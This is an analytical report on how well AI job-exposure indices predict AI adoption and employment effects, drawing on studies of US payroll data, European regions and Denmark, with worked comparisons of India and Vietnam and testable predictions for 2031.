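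If one model gave every occupation half the score that another did, countries would rank the same under both. But if the models' scores differ mostly for jobs that mix different kinds of tasks, countries with many small shops and workshops could move up or down the ranking, because one person there often keeps the accounts, serves customers and carries the stock.

Raters cannot correct errors that come from the task list. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET, the American list, has no separate category for data workers, such as the people who label material to train AI. An index built on O\*NET cannot show how exposed their work is, even in poorer countries where data work is one of the few new kinds of office work.

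### Why an average can mislead

Most indices add up a job's tasks as if they were independent. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Eloundou and colleagues gave every task equal weight and found that other weights made little difference. Mouchel and colleagues describe the original weights as depending on whether a task was central to the job. They instead weight each task by its estimated share of working time. This is more realistic when one task takes up half the day, but it still assumes that tasks don't affect one another.

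The time AI saves in a job depends partly on the order of its tasks. Lund and colleagues describe a model by Demirer, Horton and colleagues in which AI takes over runs of consecutive steps. Suppose a job has six ten-minute steps, AI can do three of them, and a person needs six minutes to check its work each time it hands over. If the three steps are consecutive, AI saves 30 minutes and needs one check, for a net gain of 24 minutes. If they alternate with human steps, three checks reduce the gain to 12 minutes. Both jobs have an exposure of 0.5, but automating the first saves twice as much time.

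The value of doing one task well can also depend on how well the others are done. If a service has five steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, and any error makes it fail, it succeeds 59% of the time. If AI raises four steps to 99%, success rises to 86%, and improving the remaining human step to 99% would then add 8.6 percentage points instead of 5.9. AI has made that worker's skill more valuable, although a simple average would rate the job as 80% exposed. This is why Murugan and colleagues warn that AI can affect jobs with the same average exposure very differently.

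Software that can identify a customer, look up the account, answer the question and record the result can handle an ordinary call-centre enquiry from start to finish. A bookkeeper in a small firm, by contrast, may have to stop between steps to find a missing receipt or ask the owner about a payment. Even if the two jobs have the same exposure score, AI is likely to replace more of the call-centre work.

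## Whether exposure scores predicted AI use and job losses

An analyst who forecasts job losses from a national exposure score assumes that people use AI most where the scores are high, and that employers then need fewer workers. Researchers have checked the assumption about use in more than a hundred countries, but nearly all the checks on jobs come from the United States and Europe.

### AI use across countries

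Murugan and colleagues compared national exposure with three companies' data on AI use. Anthropic publishes Claude use per working-age person, OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person, and Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who visit generative AI websites. Exposure alone explained 77% of the variation in Claude use across 114 countries, 81% of the variation in the ChatGPT ranking across 88 countries, and 61% of the variation in Microsoft's estimates across 106 countries. In the fitted model for Claude, an exposure score 0.10 higher, about the gap between Pakistan and the United States, goes with twelve times as much use.

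This looks like strong support for the scores until one tries simpler predictors on the same data:

| Predictors of Claude use | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| National exposure only | 77% |
| White-collar share of jobs only | 79% |
| National income per person only | 84% |
| White-collar share and income | 86% |
| White-collar share, income and exposure | 86% |

Income alone predicts a country's AI use better than exposure does, and exposure adds nothing once the model includes both income and white-collar share. Including them shrinks the gain in use associated with 0.10 more exposure from twelvefold to about 1%, and the data are consistent with anything from 59% less use to two and a half times as much. Exposure also added almost nothing in the data from OpenAI and Microsoft. Because exposure mostly reflects how many people work in offices, a government could have predicted its country's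 AI use just as well from statistics it already had.

Murugan and colleagues tested each model on the same countries they fitted it to, so even the 86% describes past use and is not a forecast for new countries. The companies' data also include use outside work, such as a student asking ChatGPT for help with an essay, so they don't measure only adoption by employers.

### Firms in countries left out of the model

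In a harder test of their locally rated scores, Garg and colleagues predicted how advanced firms' technology is and how much firms use AI in each country, using a model fitted only to the other countries. In a World Bank survey of firms' technology, the local scores gave a smaller error than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries, and the error across all 12 was 12.6% lower. In data on AI use from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, adding the local AI score reduced the error in 19 of 23 countries.

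If local scores did not help, at least 11 wins out of 12 would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, and at least 19 out of 23 about 0.1%. These figures make the result look slightly stronger than it is, because the models were trained on mostly the same countries and so tend to succeed or fail together. Wins also count equally regardless of size.

The World Bank survey test compared the exposure scores with a baseline that gave each industry a fixed score regardless of country. A language model's ratings could improve on that baseline just by reflecting that Ghana is poorer than Poland. The survey also measures technology in general, not AI specifically. The Eurostat test is stronger because its baseline already included fixed scores and measures of how ready each country was for AI. But it covers only European countries, where the local ratings differ least from the American ones. The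 rating model may also have been trained on published statistics on technology use, in which case leaving a country out of the regression does not fully exclude information about it.

Garg and colleagues also compared activities within each of 95 countries, so that a country's wealth could not drive the result. An activity took up a larger share of Claude use where its local score was higher. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the association was tiny for single tasks, at about 0.02, and 0.19 for broad groups of activities. Local ratings therefore contain some information that income does not, but not enough to forecast AI use for a particular task.

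Exposure scores do better at ranking jobs within one country. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine language models rate British work tasks and compared the ratings with what workers reported in a national survey. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, use of AI software rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and stayed below 10% in the least exposed fifth. Exposure did not predict the use of automated machinery, which suggests that the scores measure exposure to AI in particular.

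The exposure score also predicted use of other office software. A worker at the 75th percentile of exposure was about 23 percentage points more likely to use AI than one at the 25th, but the gap fell to 15 points once the researchers controlled for use of other digital tools. About a third of the apparent link with AI therefore reflected digital work in general. The remaining two thirds is stronger evidence for the scores than anything in the country rankings.

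### Young workers in exposed American jobs

It is harder to test whether more AI use means fewer jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed the firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and sorted occupations into five groups by the 2023 exposure ratings.

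Across all ages, exposure scores predicted very little about employment growth. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

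Employers mostly did this by not hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere, whereas layoffs would have raised it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work through tasks with the model. Exposure scores alone could not make this distinction. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but not in the second. Where users handed over one standard deviation more work, employment growth for young workers was about 10 percentage points lower, and this effect shrank steadily with age.

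Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a similar pattern in administrative records that match American workers to their employers. Tucker rated the exposure of combinations of industry and state instead of occupations, and estimated that in the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. This agreement matters because the ADP payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and shows a wider gap for young workers than national surveys do.

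Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, rated jobs by both what AI could do and the tasks people already use Claude for. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers but some signs of slower hiring of young people. *AI May Reshape the Labor Market by Eliminating Entry-Level Jobs*, a newsletter article (The Intellectualist, 2026), reports that entry to the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 14% since 2022 among people aged 22 to 25.

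These results are large for the workers concerned but small for a national economy. The decline in exposed jobs reduced employment at ages 22 to 25 by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other jobs offset most of that. Even without this offset, the loss would be less than 0.6% of all jobs, because this age group is less than a tenth of the sample. A forecaster using national exposure to predict total employment up to mid-2026 would therefore have had almost no effect to predict.

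The payroll sample follows only firms that existed throughout, so it cannot show whether fewer new firms opened, which matters for countries hoping to build new industries. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) sets out a test that could. It uses the 2023 ratings for 72 American industries and separates jobs created at newly opened establishments from changes at existing ones, starting in the last quarter of 2022. If a country lost a path to diversification, fewer establishments would open, so the same split would be worth making in countries with young service industries.

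### Unemployment, pay and hours

A fall in the number of young people in exposed jobs does not necessarily raise youth unemployment, since some will take other jobs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the official American household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The paper compares that summer with the previous four, and compares recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees.

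They found no significant rise. They still found none after adding graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching, whom official statistics leave out. A household survey contains few recent graduates in any month, so it could have missed a modest increase, but the result rules out the collapse that some executives had predicted for the class of 2026.

Danish data give an even smaller estimate. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used exposure scores to choose 11 exposed occupations, surveyed about 25,000 workers in them about their use of chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with those that had not. The effects on earnings and hours were smaller than 1%, as the review *AI and jobs* by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also reports.

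The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own. They cover workers of all ages, and the American data also show little change for that group. The Danish study therefore conflicts less with the American evidence on young workers than the headlines suggest. But it conflicts with Dominski and Lee's American study, which Lund and colleagues summarise. Dominski and Lee compared the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25 and found that an exposure score 10 points higher was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. If that held across the whole range of scores, the most exposed occupations should have shrunk sharply, but they grew in the payroll data.

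### Combining several scores

Researchers who test a single score usually choose the 2023 ratings. Frank, Ahn and Moro instead tested how well several scores predict which occupations' workers become unemployed, using monthly records from American state unemployment offices for 2010 to 2020. Lund and colleagues report that the scores correlated weakly with one another, some negatively, and that none predicted unemployment risk well alone. Five scores together explained 29.8% of the variation. Adding them to data on education, skills and region raised the share explained from about 57.5% to 75.5%.

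That gain of 18 points is the clearest case of scores beating a simple baseline. But the combination gives more weight to the more informative scores, and a forecaster would have to know the right weights before the unemployment happened. The period also ends two years before ChatGPT. One of the five scores rates what GPT-4 can do, and GPT-4 cannot have caused job losses in 2015. If that score helped explain unemployment then, it did so by picking up other features of the jobs, such as routine paperwork or sensitivity to recessions. The combined score may therefore identify insecure jobs well without measuring the effect of AI.

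### The estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk

The language-model ratings are only a few years old, but Frey and Osborne's estimate dates from 2013, so there has been more time to test it. They judged that 47% of American workers were in occupations with a high probability of automation (above 70%), "perhaps over a decade or two". They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model then extended the labels to 702 occupations, based on how much each job needs dexterity, creativity and social skill.

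By 2025 American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013, so the many readers who took Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of job losses were wrong. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how many jobs would disappear. Their figure came with no rate of adoption and only a loose date, so it was too imprecise to be proved wrong.

A fairer test compares occupations, as Georgieff and Milanez did in a 2021 OECD working paper that applied a later refinement of Frey and Osborne's approach to 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by about 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk jobs, so the ratings ranked occupations roughly correctly. But national averages of the ratings ranked countries in the wrong order. Every country gained jobs, and those with higher average risk in 2012 gained more.

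Frey and Osborne's older ratings would also have identified the wrong workers for the current wave of AI. They gave accountants a 94% probability of automation and software developers about 4%. Henseke and colleagues' raters place information technology professionals second of 78 occupations for exposure to generative AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* finds that exposure rises with salary in the four most recent indices it compares, but not in Frey and Osborne's ratings.

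In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tried to avoid this problem by rating tasks on features that should outlast any one model, such as how much digital training data exists and how much know-how is unwritten. The resulting index had a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 ratings and no positive relationship with the indices from before language models. Schaal takes this as a sign that the pattern of automation has changed. It also means that forecasters can learn little about a new index from an old one's good track record, and the new indices have hardly any track record.

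### European regions from 2011 to 2018

In Europe, exposure to the AI of the 2010s was associated with job growth. Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, measured exposure with an index that links ten AI applications, such as translation and image recognition, to the human abilities each job needs. Regions with more workers in exposed occupations had higher employment growth between 2011 and 2018, after allowing for research spending, the share of manufacturing and other differences. They also describe a study by Albanesi and colleagues, which found that exposed occupations' share of employment rose across 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019, particularly for occupations with younger and more skilled workers. The share of the most exposed jobs did not tend to fall in any country.

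Young workers gained most in exposed European jobs in the 2010s, but they are now losing ground in exposed American jobs. Part of the explanation may be that the software of the 2010s could assist office staff but couldn't write their reports. A simpler explanation is that European economies were moving towards office work anyway, and the index mostly identifies office work. Britain moved the same way. Henseke and colleagues found that the occupations that grew between 2017 and 2023–24 were mainly those ranked high for exposure at the start.

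In some but not all of the regional models, the link turned negative where exposure was combined with many industrial robots. Guarascio and colleagues do not present this result as causal.

*Diverging paths*, a later article by the same economists, sorts European regions into four types instead of testing a forecast. They expect AI to add jobs in capital cities and high-tech service centres such as Berlin and Prague, and to help least in southern regions that depend on farming and tourism. They see the eastern periphery as vulnerable because it relies on low-skilled manufacturing, yet it had the fastest employment growth of the four in the period they studied. Nobody has yet tested whether its recent job growth or its reliance on low-skilled manufacturing better predicts how AI will affect it.

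### Remote work, interest rates and over-hiring

How to read the evidence on young Americans depends on what else happened to exposed jobs after 2022. Most jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home. Across British occupations, the correlation between exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.82. When Henseke and colleagues first compared job adverts before and after ChatGPT, new adverts for a job at the 75th percentile of exposure had fallen by about 13% relative to those for a job at the 25th. When they then allowed adverts for remote-friendly jobs to change separately over time, the 13% fall became a 10% rise that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The result also depended on the rater, as the link was significantly positive with seven of the nine raters and slightly negative with the other two.

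Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute the decline in early-career hiring in their data to remote work. One possible reason is that newcomers are harder to train remotely. Consistent with this, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure to their own data, along with measures of how sensitive occupations are to interest rates and how many of their workers have degrees. The figures compare employment growth at ages 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in firms present since 2018:

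| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth, percentage points | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Remote work explains little of the gap here, which seems to conflict with the results from British job adverts. The British study covers adverts for workers of all ages, while this one covers the employment of young people. Exposure and suitability for remote work also have a correlation of 0.82, so few jobs are exposed but hard to do remotely, and neither study has much data for separating the two effects.

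The cause of the fall in hiring matters for poorer countries, because a job that can be done from home in Britain can also be done from Kenya. If remote work is the cause, some of those jobs may have moved abroad, and exposed occupations would be an opportunity for countries like Kenya. If AI is the cause, those countries may lose jobs in the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their results broadly hold when they consider outsourcing, but they did not track whether jobs moved to other countries.

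Rising interest rates are a weaker rival explanation. American rates rose steeply from 2022, and firms hire fewer entry-level workers when they expect borrowing to become more expensive. Tucker estimates that the rate increases could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment, and that exposed industries are not unusually sensitive to them. In the payroll data, controlling for interest rates changes the results very little, and the employment gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

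Over-hiring is more plausible for technology firms. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, notes in its *Class of 2026* series that high-tech industries, which employ about one in ten graduates, expanded at a historic pace in the early 2020s and then softened. A firm that hired two years' worth of recruits in 2021 will hire fewer in 2023 whether or not it adopts AI. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues drop technology firms and computer occupations. They also found that by November 2022 exposed jobs had already fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic level relative to other jobs, so the later decline took them below it.

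Earlier trends are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the payroll data, exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. In Britain, the pay advantage of exposed occupations has been shrinking since 2017, with a pause around 2022 and 2023. The renewed narrowing from 2024 would fit the spread of AI at work, but Henseke and colleagues do not claim to have identified an effect.

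Controlling for education weakens the case for an AI effect the most: adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and with all the controls included, the estimated range includes zero. Graduates may have fared badly in recent years for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed jobs employ many of them. Alternatively, AI may harm workers by replacing what they learned at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the AI explanation because a similar divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree, and because the divergence is strongest where people hand tasks over to the model.

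The Economic Policy Institute argues the opposite, noting that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young workers without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD also attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-standing skills mismatch. These accounts explain why young people in general are struggling, but not why American adverts for senior jobs rose by 14.7% in the year to May 2026 while those for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5%, according to Indeed data cited in the same paper. A slowdown that hits beginners first could produce that split without AI, but it would not explain why the decline is concentrated in exposed occupations.

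AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall in young workers, but the share could be small, and exposure scores alone cannot establish AI's effect.

### Feasible is not the same as used

Exposure scores also don't indicate when employers will act. Murugan and colleagues cite Massenkoff and McCrory, who found large gaps in several occupations between the tasks AI could do and the tasks people use it for.

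Henseke and colleagues cite surveys in which 36% of British workers and 43% of American workers used generative AI at work by early 2026. As use spreads, feasibility scores become a better guide to where AI will be used. Whether that use leads to job losses is still uncertain, because in Denmark chatbots spread through exposed occupations for two years without any measurable change in pay or hours. Scoring countries on observed use instead of feasibility would help account for differences in adoption, but a country whose call centres have yet to adopt AI would then score as safe, even if a client could easily replace them next year.

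### Evidence outside rich countries

The tests of AI use include many poorer countries, but they rely on website visits and chat records from a few American companies, which are weak evidence of how local employers behave. The World Bank's survey of firms is better evidence, but it covers only 12 countries in the Atlas's test and measures all kinds of technology, not just AI.

There is very little evidence on whether exposure scores predicted differences in job losses between countries. Every employment and unemployment study above covers the United States, Britain, Denmark or other mostly rich countries in Europe. Murugan and colleagues, citing a 2025 assessment by Chandar, one of the economists behind the payroll study, conclude that the data do not yet allow a comparison of how AI has changed wages or employment in different countries, so they tested their index on adoption instead.

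*AI and jobs* describes two partial exceptions. In China, job adverts shifted towards skills such as creativity and problem-solving and away from documentation and design, which AI can replace more easily. On online freelancing platforms, various studies found that demand for writing, translation and similar work fell by 20% to 50%. An early study of the platform Upwork, cited by Schaal, found that orders in the most affected occupations fell by only 2% and earnings by 5%.

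The freelance results are the most relevant to poorer countries, because the platforms let people there sell office work to foreign clients one task at a time. Those clients can switch to software overnight, since they have no staff to dismiss and no contract to wait out. Call centres with multi-year contracts should react more slowly. The fall in freelance work may therefore be an early sign of what will happen to them, or it may only reflect an unusually flexible market. No one has yet tested exposure scores against later job losses in the outsourcing industry of a poorer country.

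## India and Vietnam scored by each method

India and Vietnam are both lower-middle-income countries, but India is best known for exporting software and customer service, and Vietnam for making goods for foreign firms. Automation Atlas' *India and Viet Nam*, a web page built on Garg and colleagues' locally rated tasks, compares the two directly. The table shows its figures beside the other scores.

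| Score | India | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, 2024 | between −2.26 and 1.45 | between −2.26 and 1.45 |
| National exposure (0 to 1) | 0.217 | 0.225 |
| Atlas, average exposure level of tasks (0 to 3) | 1.386 | 1.343 |
| Atlas, highly exposed tasks (level 3) | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| Atlas, all exposed tasks (levels 2 and 3), estimated | 39% to 48% | 26% to 63% |
| Atlas, exposure of traded goods to automation | 1.397 | 1.759 |
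| Atlas, openness to goods trade | 11.9% | 87.8% |
| Main exposed export | IT and customer services | assembled electronics |

The ECI row contains little information because Chacua and Hartog list only the five highest and five lowest of 146 countries, which include neither India nor Vietnam, and give no recent trend for either. They do name Vietnam, with China and Poland, as a country whose ECI in the early 2000s was well above the level expected for its income and whose economy then grew steadily.

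Vietnam is slightly ahead of India on Murugan and colleagues' measure of national exposure, and India is slightly ahead in the Atlas, but neither gap means much. Tajikistan, at the 21st percentile of national exposure, falls between India and Vietnam.

The totals for exposed tasks are estimates. Automation Atlas' *India* reports that automation would mainly replace the worker in 17.6% of tasks and mainly assist in 4.0%, which makes 21.6%. In most countries, automation could do either in 45% to 55% of all exposed tasks, so India's total should be about 39% to 48%. For Vietnam, the site gives only the difference between replacing and assisting, which is 13.6 percentage points, the same as India's. Vietnam's average level and its share of tasks at level 3 are consistent with any total from 26% to 63%. Readers can calculate the exact figures from the ratings that Garg and colleagues released.

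The two countries differ most in traded goods. Vietnam's goods are more exposed to automation, and trade matters far more to its economy. The Atlas doesn't break exposure down by export, and none of the methods picked out assembled electronics. The table names them because they are Vietnam's largest group of exports.

### India's score depends on the weights

White-collar work accounts for 14% of employment in India but 30.4% of the wage bill. Farming, which employs 35% of workers, lowers national exposure. If exposure rose with the white-collar share of wages as it does across countries with the white-collar share of employment, weighting India's workers by pay would raise its score from 0.217 to roughly 0.26, slightly above the Philippines' employment-weighted 0.252.

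India's technology and related services exports were $246 billion in the year to March 2026, roughly 30% of all its exports of goods and services. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), by the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, puts the industry's employment at 7.5 to 8 million. The report's claim that this is 13% of the total workforce cannot be right, because India has more than 500 million workers, which makes the share at most 1.6%. An average over workers therefore gives little weight to an industry that earns nearly a third of the country's export income.

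The jobs in that industry also score far above the national average. On a scale of 0 to 3, Automation Atlas gives customer service representatives in India 2.55 and billing clerks 2.68, against an average of 1.386 for all tasks. Automation would mainly replace the worker in 65% of customer service representatives' tasks and 78% of billing clerks' tasks. A finance ministry worried about foreign currency should use the export weights, and a labour ministry worried about how many people need help should use the employment weights.

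### Vietnam's offices and factories

Vietnam has the same kinds of exposed office work. An April 2026 brief by the International Labour Organization found that generative AI could affect about 11.5 million workers, or one in five, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI reshapes work patterns in Viet Nam*. Only about one million, under 2% of the workforce, are in jobs that AI could fully automate. This share is lower than in Indonesia, the Philippines or Thailand, but nearly two-thirds of Vietnam's clerical workers are in the most susceptible roles, according to Việt Nam News' *GenAI could transform millions of jobs in Việt Nam*.

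According to Nhan Dan's *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Viet Nam*, the brief found no clear fall in jobs for young, highly educated workers in exposed sectors between 2022 and 2024, and exposed services kept growing. The period ends before AI agents could do much office work, so this is weak evidence about the next five years.

There is a better precedent for factories. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy*, by Arias, Cesar and colleagues, compared Vietnamese districts whose industries were more or less exposed to the worldwide spread of robots. Robot adoption between 2014 and 2020 raised employment and wages and drew in skilled workers, so a forecast of factory job losses based on Vietnam's exposure would have got the direction wrong. This result applies to robots in Vietnamese factories, however, and not to the separate threat from robots in customers'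 factories abroad, which led to job losses in areas of Mexico.

### Vietnam and memory chips

*Mapping AI Economic Complexity* ranks memory chips as Vietnam's top candidate for a new AI-enabling speciality in 2023, with a relatedness density of 0.163 and a complexity of 0.756. The product of these two values, 0.123, does not represent a 12% chance of entry.

The density means that 16.3% of the total proximity of memory chips comes from goods in which Vietnam already specialises. The calculation doesn't use data on how often countries with such a density went on to enter. The complexity figure measures how desirable the good is. Complex products are, if anything, harder to enter, so multiplying by complexity can rank a candidate higher even though its chance of success is lower.

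First place on the list also doesn't mean that entry is likely. Memory chips came first among at most 103 goods, and all of them may be out of reach. Across countries, higher scores did not clearly lead to more new specialities. Vietnam's trade data also measure gross exports, so if a factory imports most of a phone's parts and assembles them, Vietnam gets full credit for a speciality that may depend on know-how held elsewhere.

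### Removing an industry: an illustration

The calculation below illustrates how the methods can be combined for Vietnam and is not a forecast. It removes assembled electronics, which exposure scores suggest as the industry to remove, and then uses density to estimate how much harder it would be for Vietnam to move into memory chips.

*Mapping AI Economic Complexity* gives average proximities for 2023 of 0.212 between AI-enabling goods and 0.138 between other goods. It covers 5,047 products, of which 103 are AI-enabling. If memory chips have average links, and if their links to ordinary goods also average 0.138, their total proximity is

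$$\sum_i \varphi_{ij} \approx 102 \times 0.212 + 4{,}944 \times 0.138 \approx 704$$

Losing one speciality with a proximity of 0.212 lowers density by 0.212 ÷ 704, or 0.0003. An industry covers more than one product code, so suppose that electronics makes up 20 of Vietnam's specialities. Both this number and the number that disappear are assumptions. The last column assumes that all 20 have a proximity of 0.60 to memory chips, the threshold for a strong link on the paper's map.

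| Specialities lost, of 20 | Density with average links (0.212) | Density with strong links (0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.160 | 0.155 |
| 20 | 0.157 | 0.146 |

In the worst case, density falls by about a tenth. If the chance of entering a product within five years fell in proportion, it would drop from 5.8%, the best hit rate in the backtests of top-ten lists, to 5.2%. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 20,000 country–product pairs in each group.

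Losing electronics could still hurt Vietnam's hopes in chips. Density counts product codes, so thousands of weak links to products like footwear and furniture outweigh the 20 codes that may account for most of the relevant engineers and suppliers. In the invented example of call centres and accounting, density fell as far as it did, from 0.9 to 0.4, because there were only four activities. The size of the fall depends heavily on how the analyst divides up the economy, and exposure scores don't help with choosing those divisions.

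The same exercise fails earlier for India. Goods data leave out IT services, so India's density around any product would stay the same even if the whole IT services industry closed. Adding services would not necessarily help, because a large speciality can shrink a good deal before its RCA drops below 1. If India's exports of technology services fell by a quarter while all its other exports, and the rest of the world's, held steady, their share of India's exports would fall from 30% to about 24%. India would keep its speciality, because such services make up far less than 24% of world exports.

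An analyst could instead let a speciality shrink gradually. In NITI Aayog's worst case, customer service jobs fall from between 2 and 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.8 million by 2031, a loss of 10% to 28%. In the four-activity example, with its assumed proximities, that loss lowers density around accounting from 0.9 to between 0.85 and 0.76. The range comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of customer service jobs in 2023.

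### Predictions for 2031

Only NITI Aayog has published a dated forecast of this kind. The other rows are testable predictions derived from each method. They assume that recent relationships will continue, which the methods' inventors do not guarantee.

| Method | India by 2031 | Vietnam by 2031 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | IT services still have an RCA of 1 or more | Memory chips still have an RCA below 1 | Either one crosses the threshold and stays there for several years |
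| Relatedness density | The 100 missing goods with the highest density in 2026 yield more new specialities than the 100 with the highest RCA | The same | The RCA list does as well or better |
| ECI | Income per person grows faster than Vietnam's only if India's ECI in 2026 is further above what its income implies | The reverse | The country with the smaller gap grows faster |
| National exposure | The share of working-age people using generative AI is about 1.6 percentage points lower than Vietnam's | About 1.6 points higher than India's | India's share is higher |
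| Atlas | Clerical jobs shrink as a share of employment | The same, and factory jobs grow more slowly than factory exports | The clerical share holds steady, or factory jobs keep pace with exports |
| NITI Aayog, worst case | 6 million jobs in technology services and 1.8 million in customer service | No forecast | Either total is well above this |

The national exposure row carries almost no information, despite its apparent precision. The 1.6 points come from multiplying a gap of 0.008 by the slope that Murugan and colleagues fitted to Microsoft's data, and differences in income or internet access could easily outweigh them. The persistence row is likely to be right, so it isn't very informative either. The relatedness row probably won't beat a simpler ranking of products by the small amounts a country already exports, which has done at least as well in past backtests.

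NITI Aayog's forecast is more useful, but it needs a fixed way of counting jobs. Its upper case is 10 million jobs in technology services and 3.1 million in customer service, if India trains enough people in AI. The trade body Nasscom, which worked on the report, uses a narrower count in its annual reviews. Nasscom's figures for the year to March 2026 show 135,000 jobs added and 2.3% growth, which imply a workforce of about 6 million. Anyone who checked the forecast against that count would conclude that the worst case had already happened, even though the industry was still hiring.

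By Nasscom's count, the workforce would reach about 6.7 million by March 2031 if it grew 2.3% a year. A total below 6 million would mean that the industry had shrunk, as in the worst case. A total between the two would mean slower growth, but the cause would not be clear from the count alone.

The worst case also cuts more jobs than the report's own productivity evidence supports. The consultancy BCG studied more than 35 pilot projects and found that AI raised productivity across software development by 10% to 20%. If clients bought the same amount of software, that would cut the staff needed by 9% to 17%, compared with the 20% to 25% cut in technology jobs in the worst case. The gap could close quickly, because the pilots predate the current generation of coding agents. It could also widen if cheaper software leads clients to order more, as the upper case assumes.

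Comparing types of work within the industry would separate the effect of AI from other causes better than total staff numbers do. The report forecasts gains of 15% to 25% in writing code, testing and documentation, but less than 10% in running networks and infrastructure. If AI is the cause of job losses, staff numbers in coding and testing should fall relative to those in network operations by 2031. If the cause is a weak world economy or American restrictions on outsourcing, the two should fall together.

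Vietnam's clerical workers allow a similar test. The International Labour Organization's count implies that even if every fully automatable job disappeared, Vietnam would lose under 2% of its employment, which ordinary growth could hide within a year or two. Clerical jobs should still shrink relative to sales or care work, and labour-force surveys could show it. Trade records for 2031 will show whether Vietnam's RCA in memory chips has reached 1, but that single result can't show whether 0.163 was a good forecast. Testing the forecasts would require recording the scores of all 103 goods across many countries now and checking them against the 2031 records.
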